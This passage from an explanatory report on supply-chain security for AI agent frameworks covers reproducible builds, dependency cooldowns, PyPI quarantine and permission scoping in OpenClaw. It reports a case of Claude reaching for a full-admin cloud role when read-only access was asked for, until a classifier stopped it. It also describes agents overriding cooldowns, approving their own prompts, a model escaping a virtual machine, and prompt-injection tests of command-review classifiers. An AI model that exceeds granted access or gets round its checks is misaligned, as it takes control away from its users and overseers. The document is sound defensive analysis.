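2. It builds the package from the public source code in a minimal environment.
3. It removes known harmless differences, such as archive compression, from its own copy and the published one, then compares them.
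4. If they match, Google publishes an attestation with the build instructions, so that anyone can repeat the build.

The attestation comes from someone other than the publisher, so an attacker can't produce one just by stealing the publisher's credentials. When the automated rules fail, people can write the build instructions by hand. The service covers npm, PyPI and crates.io, but rebuilds only the most popular packages in each, according to Google's *OSS Rebuild*.

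Even popular packages often fail verification. Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with their own tool on 600 packages, half of which OSS Rebuild already tracked. OSS Rebuild verified 158 and their tool verified 331. They had an interest in the result and may not have used OSS Rebuild's best settings. OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it tracked, verifying 46% to their tool's 39%, because some had handwritten instructions for more complicated JavaScript builds.

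Coverage can be patchy. In Dietrich and White's tests, OSS Rebuild could not rebuild LiteLLM 1.83.13, released after the March attack, because it did not support the project's build tool. Macaron failed on a later test version, 1.84.0rc1, because it could not get one of the tools the build required.

A successful rebuild is good evidence that a package matches its public source, but a missing one is little evidence of tampering. OSS Rebuild publishes no attestation for a package that contains code missing from the public source, but it also publishes none when it can't work out how to build a legitimate package. Dietrich and White warn that engineers would soon start ignoring a tool that raised an alarm for every rebuild that wasn't identical.

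Suozzo also says OSS Rebuild can detect backdoors like the one in XZ by watching for unusual activity during a build. This is plausible, since XZ's build unpacked a program from a test file, but the announcement includes no test of this claim. OSS Rebuild also doesn't cover the Linux distributions that shipped XZ.

### Checking an agent framework

Much of the code in agent frameworks and their add-ons is JavaScript or Python that developers publish almost as they wrote it, so a reviewer can often compare a package with its source without rebuilding it. LiteLLM 1.82.8 and the malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework each contained a `.pth` file that was not in the source code, so comparing file names alone would have revealed the extra file. Comparing postmark-mcp with Postmark's own repository would have shown the added line that copied every email to the developer. Cline compared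 its packages with the source file by file, but only after it was attacked.

Solarin and colleagues found that plain npm packages, whose developers only packed up their files, matched their source less often than packages built with a bundler, a tool that combines many source files into a few. Packing can rewrite metadata or alter files in ways that vary, while a good bundler produces the same output each time. However, a person can read the differences in a plain package, whereas a small change in a bundle may be buried in a very long line of compressed code.

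A comparison tool can also miss an attack if it ignores too much. The install hook in Cline 2.3.0 was in `package.json`, which mostly holds metadata, so a tool that skipped the whole file would have reported the malicious release as a match. Solarin and colleagues ignore only the fields in that file that can't run code.

Native modules, which developers compile for a specific type of computer, are much harder to reproduce because the result depends on the compiler and its settings. They ranked near the bottom in Solarin and colleagues' npm results, and compiled Python packages also did badly. Docker images do worse still. Reproducible Builds describes a study of 2,000 GitHub repositories in which only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible with default settings.

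A signed Mac app contains a signature that only the developer can make, so outsiders have to remove it from the published copy before comparing the rest with their own build.

OpenClaw's lock file would help a rebuilder reproduce the core, but each dependency that npm chooses at install time would need a separate check. Skills usually have no build step, so a reviewer can compare the published files directly with their source. This would not have helped against ClawHavoc, because its skills had no clean source to compare against.

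### What lies outside any build

Reproducible builds do not detect malicious code that is already in the source. The typo that disabled a security feature in XZ was in the Git repository, so any rebuild from that source would have included it. Rebuilding makes it harder to hide code outside the source, but someone still has to read and understand the source.

An agent's behaviour also depends on content outside the build, such as the recommendations on the `money-radar` publisher's website. The publisher could have changed those recommendations, and a reviewer comparing an installed copy of `money-radar` with the published one would still have found that they matched.

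Most users rely on a language model that runs on a company's servers, so they have no copy to hash and no direct way to tell when the model changes. Comparing its answers over time wouldn't prove a change, since the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. Users can hash an open-weight model they download, but almost nobody could afford to repeat the training to check whether it matches its supposed source.

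An agent's memory comes from its user's conversations and tasks, so there is no official version to compare it with. The same is true of skills that an agent writes for itself. An OpenClaw agent could therefore follow an instruction planted in its memory even if every installed package matched its rebuilt copy.

### Is it worth the work for a small project?

Rebuilding releases takes little computing time. Dietrich and White ran two rebuild tools on 10,449 releases in about 24 days on one Mac, or a little over three minutes per release. Solarin and colleagues spent longer investigating a sample of mismatches by hand, 30 to 60 minutes on each.

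Of the causes of mismatches that Solarin and colleagues identified, 61% involved different tool versions, files generated only in the release workflow, or changes the workflow made to the source. A small project can avoid most of these by pinning its build tools, keeping every build step in the repository and tagging the exact commit it releases. In Python, the choice of packaging tool also matters. Many packages made with hatchling matched with little or no adjustment, while those made with the old `setup.py` method rarely did.

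Reproducible builds reveal tampering only if someone compares the published package with a rebuilt one. A project could run a job that downloads each new release from the registry, rebuilds it from source and alerts the maintainers if the two differ. The job should use a separate account with no publishing rights, so that an attacker who hijacks the release pipeline can't also disable the alerts. A check like this could have alerted Cline within minutes of the malicious upload, but it would not have helped people who installed the release before the alert.

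Reproducibility is best checked at release, because old builds become harder to repeat. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, checks apps for reproducibility when it publishes them. According to Reproducible Builds, researchers later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those were still identical. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures.

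For a small framework written in plain JavaScript or Python, comparing builds at release time is probably worth a few days of setup. A team that ships native modules or a desktop app would need much more time to make everything reproducible. That team should probably first adopt trusted publishing and stop accepting token-based uploads, since that takes less work and blocks the method attackers used against Cline.

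## Pinned versions and waiting periods

Besides using signatures and rebuilds to judge a new release, users can protect themselves by waiting before they install it. Pinning a version keeps them on it until they decide to change. A waiting period, usually called a cooldown, makes their installer ignore any version published within the last few days.

### What a lock file protects

When a project has a lock file, the installer downloads exactly the versions listed there and stops if a file's hash differs from the one in the lock file. The list includes indirect dependencies, so it can be long. In *5 posts tagged “dependency-cooldowns”*, Willison ran pip's new `pip lock` command on two Python tools and got a 519-line file.

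The hashes matter because a version number alone doesn't determine which files are installed. Until PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, projects could add files to old releases that users had already pinned. Before setting the limit, PyPI checked how many projects it would disrupt and found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release that old, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026).

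Many people don't pin versions. PyPI compared downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions with the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, and estimated that 40 to 50% of installs fetched whatever version was newest. A lock file made before the attack would have protected those users.

A lock file would not have protected a developer who updated it during the LiteLLM attack, because the installer would have recorded the malware with a correct hash. A lock file also covers only the project it belongs to. The engineer who reported the attack had a project pinned to an older, safe version of LiteLLM, but the malware reached his laptop through a different tool, which fetched the newest version when his code editor started the tool.

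### Which installers support cooldowns

A cooldown helps when the user does want a newer version. In uv, it takes one line in a settings file:

```
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

"P3D" means three days. A user with this setting who installed Microsoft's agent-framework on 17 November 2026 would have received the clean version 1.26.0, which was five days old by Read's timeline, rather than either malicious version published that evening. PyPI recommends setting the cooldown for the whole computer, so it applies to every install.

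Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, tracks which tools have added the feature:

| Installer | Language | Cooldown available since |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | September 2025 |
| Yarn | JavaScript | September 2025 |
| Bun | JavaScript | October 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | February 2026 |
| uv | Python | December 2025, for a rolling period |
| pip | Python | April 2026, for a rolling period |
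| Bundler | Ruby | June 2026 |
| Cargo | Rust | August 2026, in test versions only |

Users of pip and uv have to set a cooldown themselves. pnpm has applied a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The code editor VS Code waits only two hours before it updates an extension automatically, and it skips the wait for a few publishers, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Two hours can still be enough, since Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* mentions a backdoored VS Code extension that was available for 18 minutes.

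The tools also differ in how they treat lock files. Bundler accepts any version already in the lock file, however new, while pnpm 11 can reject one that is too new. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes how this caused some projects' automated builds to fail. pnpm's approach is less convenient but safer, since a colleague or an update bot might have just added a malicious version to the lock file.

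A cooldown also needs a trustworthy date. npm and PyPI record when they received each upload, but for GitHub Actions, Dependabot uses the commit date, which whoever writes the commit can choose. The Trivy attackers' commits carried old dates, and the attackers moved existing tags, so a cooldown had no update to delay. Pinning the action to a full commit SHA would have protected its users.

### How the LiteLLM malware was found

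Waiting helps only if someone finds the malware and the registry removes it before the wait ends. In FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, Callum McMahon, the engineer who reported the attack, published a record of how he found it.

At 10:58 UTC on 24 March 2026, six minutes after the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.8, McMahon's editor started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM. His laptop was soon running 11,000 Python processes, and he forced it to restart at 11:09. Four minutes later he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate.

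Claude Code at first wrongly told McMahon that the encoded commands he had seen were "not malware" and blamed a runaway copy of itself, then an editor update. McMahon typed in the start of one command from a photo he had taken of the screen, and at 11:40 a search for that text led Claude Code to the malicious file in LiteLLM. He had Claude Code download a fresh copy in an isolated container, which confirmed at 11:58 that PyPI was still serving the malware. He then emailed PyPI's security team, using an address Claude Code had given him, and published a warning a few minutes later.

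The AI assistant enabled someone without training in security research to produce a confirmed malware report about 45 minutes after their laptop froze. But a user who accepted its first explanation would have stopped investigating and left the malware installed.

Trend Micro puts the first malicious upload at 10:39. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes later, which would have been 11:58, so the report was probably McMahon's. PyPI blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after the report. McMahon's test download also supports PyPI's figure for the attack's duration over FutureSearch's shorter one.

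This speed was partly luck. According to InfoQ, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug that crashed McMahon's laptop.

### How PyPI quarantines a package

Before 2024, PyPI's administrators had to delete malicious projects, which is hard to undo. They can now quarantine a project instead, which hides it from installers and stops its owner from changing it, but lets an administrator restore it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the first few months and later cleared only one. In the first design, quarantine applied to a whole project, so quarantining an established package would also have blocked its clean versions.

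PyPI had one full-time security employee and volunteer administrators, who could not always respond at night or on weekends. It therefore planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports. Reports from security researchers whom PyPI trusts carry more weight. Under one proposal, two reports from trusted researchers would trigger a quarantine, as would one from a trusted researcher and one from any other user.

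Automatic quarantine is now in use, and it stopped the malicious releases of telnyx. The first report came 1 hour and 45 minutes after publication, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 57 minutes later. The time from first report to quarantine was 45 minutes shorter for LiteLLM, where reports from 13 users sped up the response. Automation removes the wait for an administrator, but trusted researchers still have to examine the package and report it.

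PyPI closed 66% of its 2025 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Three days is therefore usually enough time for PyPI to act on a malicious package once someone has reported it.

### What a three-day cooldown would have stopped

The table compares six attacks covered in earlier sections. The time for XZ runs until the public report, and the time for event-stream runs until npm's security team learned of the attack.

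| Software | Exposure time | How the attacker could publish | Would three days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft agent-framework | About 55 minutes | Unexplained, possibly a stolen token or account | Yes |
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Stolen credentials | Yes |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Stolen credentials | Yes |
| Cline | About 8 hours | Stolen token | Yes |
| XZ Utils | 34 days | Trusted maintainer | No |
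| event-stream | 78 days, or 83 by CNCF's release date | Trusted maintainer | No |

Datadog Security Labs calculates in *dependency cooldowns* that even a 12-hour wait would also have blocked the malicious axios and Nx releases. William Woodruff, whose November 2025 blog post did much to popularise cooldowns, examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* draws on 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, most of which a cooldown could have stopped.

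Waiting before installing a new release protects against thefts that other users are likely to notice, but not against an attacker who patiently becomes a trusted maintainer. A hurried attacker usually tries to steal everything from everyone who installs the release, while a trusted maintainer can hide the code and choose the victims. The malicious code in event-stream targeted the Copay wallet, so most other users had little chance of noticing a problem, however long Copay's developers waited to update.

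These reviews probably make cooldowns look somewhat better than they are, because they include only attacks that someone found. Datadog also warns that attackers may program malware to stay inactive until the cooldown has passed. Such malware would avoid the kind of accident that exposed the LiteLLM attack, though a scanner that reads the code could still find it.

The postmark-mcp case falls between the two groups. The public malware record appeared nine days after the developer added the line that copied users' emails, so a three-day wait might have been too short. Woodruff recommends seven days. GitHub chose three to avoid delaying legitimate updates longer than necessary.

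### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait before updating rely on others to get hacked first. If everyone waited three days, an attack might go unnoticed for three days longer.

*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Woodruff's reply that security companies have a financial reason to scan new releases immediately, and that some people will always want the latest version. In a forum thread posted by carlana, Woodruff added that scanners had detected the LiteLLM malware without needing its victims. McMahon's account casts doubt on this, since the first report to PyPI apparently came from a victim. Scanners might have caught the malware soon afterwards, and Koi's scanner did find postmark-mcp. Woodruff's reply is therefore reasonable, but detection would probably be slower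 if nobody installed new releases early.

Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new release for a few days before distributing it. During that time, scanners could examine the release and the registry would notify its maintainers. Cline's maintainers would have learned of version 2.3.0 before any user could install it. Woodruff agrees that this would be better, but thinks it is hard to take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it. One reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that someone who maintains several libraries, each depending on the last, might have to wait for each one in turn.

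### Late security fixes

A cooldown can also delay fixing a vulnerability that attackers already know about. Another of Brockmeier's readers argued that language models have made this delay more dangerous, because an attacker can use one to work out what a fix changed and write an exploit for the old version.

Most tools therefore allow exceptions. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the waiting period if the user's current version has a published security advisory. With pip, the user can set the waiting period to zero for one install.

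An attacker could try to use these exceptions by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. If the exception requires a public advisory, the attacker would have to publish one or wait for a real one, and an advisory draws attention to the release. Letting maintainers mark their own releases as urgent would be much weaker, since an attacker who stole a maintainer's account could mark a malicious release the same way.

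For a personal agent that accepts only local connections, waiting three days to install a release is usually less risky than installing it immediately. Someone whose OpenClaw Gateway is open to the internet should install fixes for it as soon as they are released.

### How OpenClaw handles pinning and updates

OpenClaw used to include a lock file in its npm package, but stopped because npm 12 dropped support for such files, according to OpenClaw's *Dependency locking*. Installing an exact version of OpenClaw from npm therefore no longer pins its dependencies. Most of its official plugins include their dependencies in the package, so these are fixed for each plugin version.

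npm's cooldown could partly fill the gap in the core, because it applies to dependencies too. But in July 2026, OpenClaw's own update commands turned that setting off while they ran, according to OpenClaw's *Updating*. The project's reason was that someone who runs an update wants the selected release now. That is a fair reason to skip the wait for OpenClaw itself. However, it also allows npm to install a dependency that a stranger published minutes earlier, which the user never selected. Users who want to keep the cooldown can run npm's install command directly.

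OpenClaw's automatic updater is off by default. In July, the updater on the stable channel waited 6 hours before installing a new release, plus up to 12 more hours that varied between installations. This delay is longer than the attacks on agent-framework, LiteLLM and Telnyx lasted, and for most installations longer than the attack on Cline. The slower extended-stable channel never installs updates automatically, according to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*, while the beta channel starts updating as soon as it finds a new release.

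A later edition of OpenClaw's *Updating* explains that the updater now starts the new version on a copy of the user's data before switching to it. This can catch a release that crashes, but a malicious release would already be running during the test.

Plugins have stricter rules. A plugin pinned to an exact npm version stays pinned through updates, according to OpenClaw's *uninstall and update*. If the downloaded file's hash differs from the recorded one, OpenClaw prompts the user before continuing, and an unattended update normally stops.

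Users can also install a specific version of a ClawHub skill, which ClawHub's tool records in a lock file, according to vishal8shah's *Safe Skill Installation Guide*. One command updates every tracked skill. OpenClaw's *Skills* describes a trust check before each community download, but none of the commands it lists sets a minimum age. A three-day wait would have protected people from much of ClawHavoc, since the attackers uploaded most of the skills the day before Koi exposed them. It would not have stopped `omnicogg`, which people could still download about two months after JFrog exposed it.

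### Agents that install software themselves

A cooldown set for the whole computer applies to pip and npm installs whether a person or an agent runs them. But an agent with shell access can override it with one command-line option. Even with no attacker involved, an agent might do this to finish its task after an install fails because the requested version is too new. A malicious skill could also include the override in its instructions.

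A cooldown doesn't apply when a skill has the agent download a script from a website, because no registry has recorded when the script appeared and the installer that enforces the cooldown never runs. The fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc worked this way.

A delay on the server is harder for an agent to skip than one set on the user's computer. gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, is testing an address that holds back new packages for 48 hours. No installer option can shorten that wait. An agent could still switch to another server, unless something outside the agent blocked the connection.

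## Permission scoping

Permission scoping gives each program only the access its task requires, which limits what hostile software can do if it gets onto a user's computer despite signatures, rebuilds and waiting periods. Security engineers call this least privilege, a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

An agent that sends a parent homework reminders needs to read email from one school and write to one Telegram chat. It doesn't need to delete messages, open tax returns or run shell commands. An attacker who took over an agent with only those two permissions could read the school's emails and send false reminders, but couldn't get into the parent's bank account.

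### Who enforces the limit

Suppose the user requires the agent to ask before sending an email. A malicious skill can cause the model to request the email tool, but the framework's core holds the request until the user answers. If the core itself is compromised, the rule offers no protection, because the core has the mailbox token and the attacker's code can use it to contact the email provider directly without prompting the user.

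A poisoned OpenClaw plugin or dependency can ignore the approval policy because it runs in the same process as the core. A hostile package outside that process could still try to change the policy, which, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, is stored by default in a database in the user's `~/.openclaw` folder.

A flaw that OpenClaw fixed in January 2026 let an attacker use the Gateway to change the rules for tools and run commands. Bhardwaj explains that if a user clicked a malicious link, OpenClaw's control page sent its login token to the attacker. This was not a supply-chain compromise, because nobody had tampered with the code, but an attacker who tampered with OpenClaw's core would have the same control over the rules.

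A limit restrains the core only if it comes from something the core can't change. That could be the operating system, the email provider, or a credential broker, which is a separate program that holds the passwords and makes requests for the agent.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Against a hostile skill | Against a hostile core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | The framework | Work if the user reads them | Fail, because the core can skip them |
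| Skill manifests, which list the access a skill needs | The framework, if anyone | Block undeclared access | Fail |
| Sandbox around the tools | The operating system, with settings the framework chooses | Confines commands and files | Fails, because the core is outside it |
| Sandbox around the whole framework | The operating system, with settings the user chooses | Confines the skill to what the framework can reach | Protects other files, but not the tokens inside |
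| Separate accounts | The operating system or the email provider | Limit the skill to what is in the account | Work equally well, if the core can't reach the main account |
| OAuth scopes, which limit what a token can do | The email provider | Block actions outside the scope | Work equally well |
| Credential broker | A separate program or service | Hides the password and can refuse requests | Works if the core can't read or change the broker |

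None of these limits can stop an attacker from misusing access that the agent needs. If an agent is allowed to send email, an attacker who controls the agent can send email through it, no matter who enforces the permission.

### Approval prompts

OpenClaw can ask the user to approve shell commands, although it doesn't by default. In its `ask` mode, commands on an allowlist run immediately and anything else waits for an answer. If OpenClaw can't reach anyone, it blocks the command unless the user has chosen a different fallback.

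An approval prompt is useful only if the command that runs is the one the user saw. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command and working folder, and checks the program file again before starting it. If a script changes after the user approves it, OpenClaw refuses to run it. These checks are less complete for programs that load other files as they run.

An agent that can control the screen might try to click "allow" on its own requests. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's built-in screenshots and blocks the built-in computer control while a request is waiting. These protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' automation tools.

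Allowlists can permit much more than users expect. Someone who adds `python3` has allowed every program written in Python, including any the agent writes later. OpenClaw lets users restrict the entry to a particular script, such as `python3 safe.py`, but a general entry for `python3` in the same list would undo the restriction. OpenClaw also has a setting, off by default, that requires approval for code typed directly into a command.

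The maintainers describe approvals as a way to reduce accidents. An approved command can change any file accessible to the account or sandbox it runs in. In its draft threat model, OpenClaw rated the risk from manipulated tool requests as high even with approvals, because the protection "relies on user judgment".

### How carefully people read the prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands in those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate isn't evidence that people approve without reading.

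Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was obviously dangerous. A real attacker would try to make a harmful command look routine, and therefore harder to catch.

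A parent with a personal agent might see fewer permission prompts than a programmer and get less tired of them, but would also be less likely to understand a shell command. Prompts in ordinary language, such as "Send this message to your sister?", would probably work better for them, but Anthropic's study did not test such prompts.

### Asking a model to review commands

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second automated check, called a classifier, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic ran the classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen, and it blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People refused 6 that the classifier allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

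Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so ordinary use should produce fewer misses.

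Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even when the latest models ran with permission checks turned off.

OpenClaw has a similar review mode, which users have to turn on. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes how it handles a command:

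1. If the command is on the allowlist or matches a fixed safety rule, it runs.
2. Otherwise, a reviewing model receives the command, its arguments, the working folder and the names of any environment variables. The user can choose a stronger model for this than the one running the agent.
3. The reviewer can allow the command to run once. If it is unsure, or the command contains text that tries to influence its decision, OpenClaw asks the user.

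OpenClaw's description of the review packet doesn't mention the user's original request. If the packet omits it, the reviewer might find it hard to tell whether sending a file is part of the task. Both review systems also depend on the framework to pass on the command, so a hostile core could run it without review.

### What Trail of Bits found in OpenClaw

A framework can also fail to apply its own rules by mistake. Trail of Bits carried out its 2026 audit of OpenClaw through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to help open-source projects. OpenClaw confirmed the audit on its blog, but the details here come from ClawBeat's AI-generated summary of the project's account. Of the 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, 2 were rated high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. Version 2026.8.1 and the long-term release, 2026.7.33, include fixes for everything that needed action.

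Several of the recurring problems concerned permissions:

- **Permissions did not always carry across the steps of a request.** For example, if someone with read-only access asked for a report, and the agent started a second task to write it, the restriction might not apply to that task.
- **The same thing could have several internal names.** A rule that blocked access under one name might not apply under another.
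- **The check and the action could involve different things.** OpenClaw might approve access to one resource and then use another.
- **Long-running tasks could keep old permissions.** If a user withdrew access halfway through, the task might carry on as before.

The examples are illustrative because the summary does not describe individual bugs. These mistakes are easy to make in an agent because a single request can pass through many tools and sessions over several hours. A conventional program often acts immediately after checking permission, which leaves less time for a mismatch to develop between the permission and the action.

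The audit was part of a much larger effort. In a post on how OpenClaw handles security reports, Steinberger says the project counted 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. One invalid report, for example, was that someone who already had the login token could do harm. He also says the team fixed real problems with sandbox escapes and with connections that gained wider permissions when they reconnected.

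Such repairs leave a hostile skill with fewer gaps to exploit in OpenClaw. They would not help if an attacker controlled the core and could remove the checks.

### Skill manifests and formal analysis

A skill's manifest might state that the skill only needs to read email, and the framework could then refuse every other request. Most agent add-ons don't list the permissions they need. Bhardwaj notes that MCP servers describe the inputs and outputs of their tools but not the access they need, so a server that offers to search files could also run shell commands.

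Bhardwaj's own system, SkillFortify, tries to prove before installation that a skill stays within its declared access. It uses four levels of access, in increasing order: NONE, READ, WRITE and ADMIN. In simplified form, if *D(r)* is the level a skill declares for a resource *r*, and *A(r)* is the highest level the analysis finds that it might use, the skill passes only if

*A(r)* ≤ *D(r)* for every resource *r*.

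A skill that declares READ for email and NONE for the network would fail the analysis if it contained code to contact a website. The analysis deliberately overestimates what the code might do, so if the overestimate is within the declared limits, the real behaviour must be too, at least for the kinds of behaviour the model covers.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms, for an F1 score of 96.15%. Bhardwaj also tried tracing how information flows through a skill, but this found nothing that simpler pattern matching had missed.

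The proof assumes a perfect sandbox. In practice, an uncompromised framework has to hold the skill to its declared limits while it runs. A skill can also do harm within those limits. For example, the `email` skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker would have had good reason to declare that it sends email.

### Other research on limiting agents

Researchers have also built systems that check each action while the agent is working. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one called CaMeL, which separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. The software running the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can block unsafe actions, such as sending a document to an address that appeared in a stranger's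 email.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a fairly small loss of usefulness for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But CaMeL trusts the instructions given to the planning model, so it would also trust the text of a hostile skill if a user installed the skill and the framework passed its text to that model.

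*Progent* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) checks tool requests against written rules, which can restrict how an agent uses a tool as well as which tools it can use. For example, a rule might let an agent send email only to its owner. Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks to 0% on several benchmarks while the agents remained about as useful. The rules have to fit the task, which is easier on a benchmark, where the tasks are known, than for a personal assistant that could be asked to do anything.

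*MiniScope* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to work out the narrowest permissions that cover a request, then prompts the user to grant them, much as a phone app does. In tests based on ten popular applications, it added 1% to 6% to the time agents took. This figure doesn't measure how well people respond to the permission prompts.

*Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler et al., 2025) applies phone-style permissions to MCP servers. Its system, AgentBound, restricts a server to a list of permissions without changing the server's code. It can also generate that list from the server's source code, with 80.9% accuracy on 296 popular servers. A person would still have to correct the errors, or accept that some lists will be too broad and others will stop a server from working.

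All four systems work only if the framework is uncompromised, because the framework, or software it starts, applies the rules. AgentBound could restrict a hostile MCP server, which makes it the closest of the four to a defence against supply-chain attacks. It would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp from sending hidden copies of emails, because that server needed to contact Postmark to send any email and the copies went out through the same connection.

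### Sandboxes and separate accounts

To protect against a hostile core, a user has to run the entire framework in a sandbox, such as a container, a virtual machine or a spare computer, and start that sandbox without the framework's help. The core then can't read the user's tax returns or use the browser in which the user is logged in to a bank, but it can still use any tokens the user put in the sandbox.

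Sandboxes can fail too. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine people use to contain agents, and it succeeded three times. In the last escape, it found three previously unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working attack. Most of the malware in the attacks of 2025 and 2026 just read well-known files, which a virtual machine would have kept out of reach. But attackers with similar models may soon be able to escape virtual machines, so a spare computer is a safer choice for an agent with valuable access.

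Limits on network connections can also make theft harder. In its draft threat model, OpenClaw rated the risk of data theft through web requests as high and recommended a list of permitted web addresses. If a firewall outside the agent enforced the list, the limits would apply even to a hostile core. Such a firewall would have stopped the malware in Microsoft's agent-framework from reaching webhook.site, unless the user had allowed that address. But an agent that uses Telegram must be able to reach Telegram, so it could still send stolen data to the attacker's account there.

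Giving agents separate accounts limits what a compromised agent can steal. Steinberger recommends giving each group of people who trust one another its own agent and credentials. One person can also split agents by task. For example, a coding agent could run without access to a mailbox, while a mail agent runs without a shell. The two would also need separate user accounts on the computer, or hostile code in the coding agent could read the mail agent's token.

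Steinberger gave this advice in response to *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objected that the researchers had disabled guardrails and given the agents broad shell access without a sandbox, then presented this as normal use. The objection is only partly fair, because OpenClaw also gives agents an unsandboxed shell by default.

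### OAuth scopes and credential brokers

When a user connects an agent to Gmail through OAuth, Google asks which kinds of access, called scopes, to allow and issues a token limited to them. Google checks the token on every request, so a compromised framework core with a read-only token gets an error if it tries to delete a message, whatever its own code permits.

An agent that picks its own permissions may choose broad ones because they are more likely to work. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude instead tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and a classifier stopped it.

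Scopes usually distinguish between actions, such as reading and sending, but not between individual messages. A credential broker can apply finer rules. It keeps the Gmail token and gives the agent a separate key that works only with the broker. The broker could then return only messages from the last day, leave out anything from a bank and refuse more than a hundred requests an hour.

The broker has to run somewhere the core can't interfere with it, such as another user account, another computer or a hosted service. OpenClaw's Secret Store helps against a hostile skill, but a hostile program running as the same user could probably read the store's unencrypted passwords directly.

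A broker is also one more piece of software that an attacker can compromise. In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, attackers hid the malware in the proxy server, which can act as a broker for the keys to many language models. A small broker with few dependencies and infrequent updates would be a harder target than an agent framework that changes every few days.

### An agent that summarises the morning's email

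Suppose someone wants an agent to read new email at 7 a.m. and send a short summary by Telegram, but an attacker has put a malicious update into the framework's core.

**With full mailbox access**, the attacker can do anything the owner can do with the mailbox. They can take over the owner's account at an online shop by requesting a password reset, then delete the reset email. They can also write to the owner's contacts from the owner's address.

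Gmail's read-only scope, `gmail.readonly`, seems suited to an agent that only writes summaries. It prevents an attacker from sending or deleting anything, but it exposes every message in the mailbox, including old ones and any that arrive during the attack. The attacker can still request a password reset, read the link and open it on their own computer. The owner may notice the reset email because the attacker can't delete it, but probably too late if it arrives at 3 a.m.

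Gmail also has a narrower scope, `gmail.metadata`, which shows senders and subject lines but not message text, so it would keep reset links from the attacker. However, some services put login codes in the subject line, and a summary of subject lines alone would not be very useful.

**With a forwarding filter**, the agent never connects to the main mailbox. The owner creates a second mailbox and sets the main one to forward new messages from chosen senders, such as the school and a few colleagues. The agent gets a read-only token for the second mailbox. Password-reset emails from the shop stay in the main mailbox, along with everything that arrived before the owner created the filter.

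The filter should list what to forward rather than what to leave out, because a filter that excluded only messages containing "password reset" would still forward one worded "Choose a new password" or written in another language. The owner also has to avoid using the second mailbox as the login or recovery address for any account.

With this arrangement, the summary will leave out a message from a new teacher until the owner approves the teacher's address. The attacker can still read everything the filter forwards, and an email from an approved sender could still contain a prompt injection. If the agent needs to reply to messages, it will have to use a different address or get more access.

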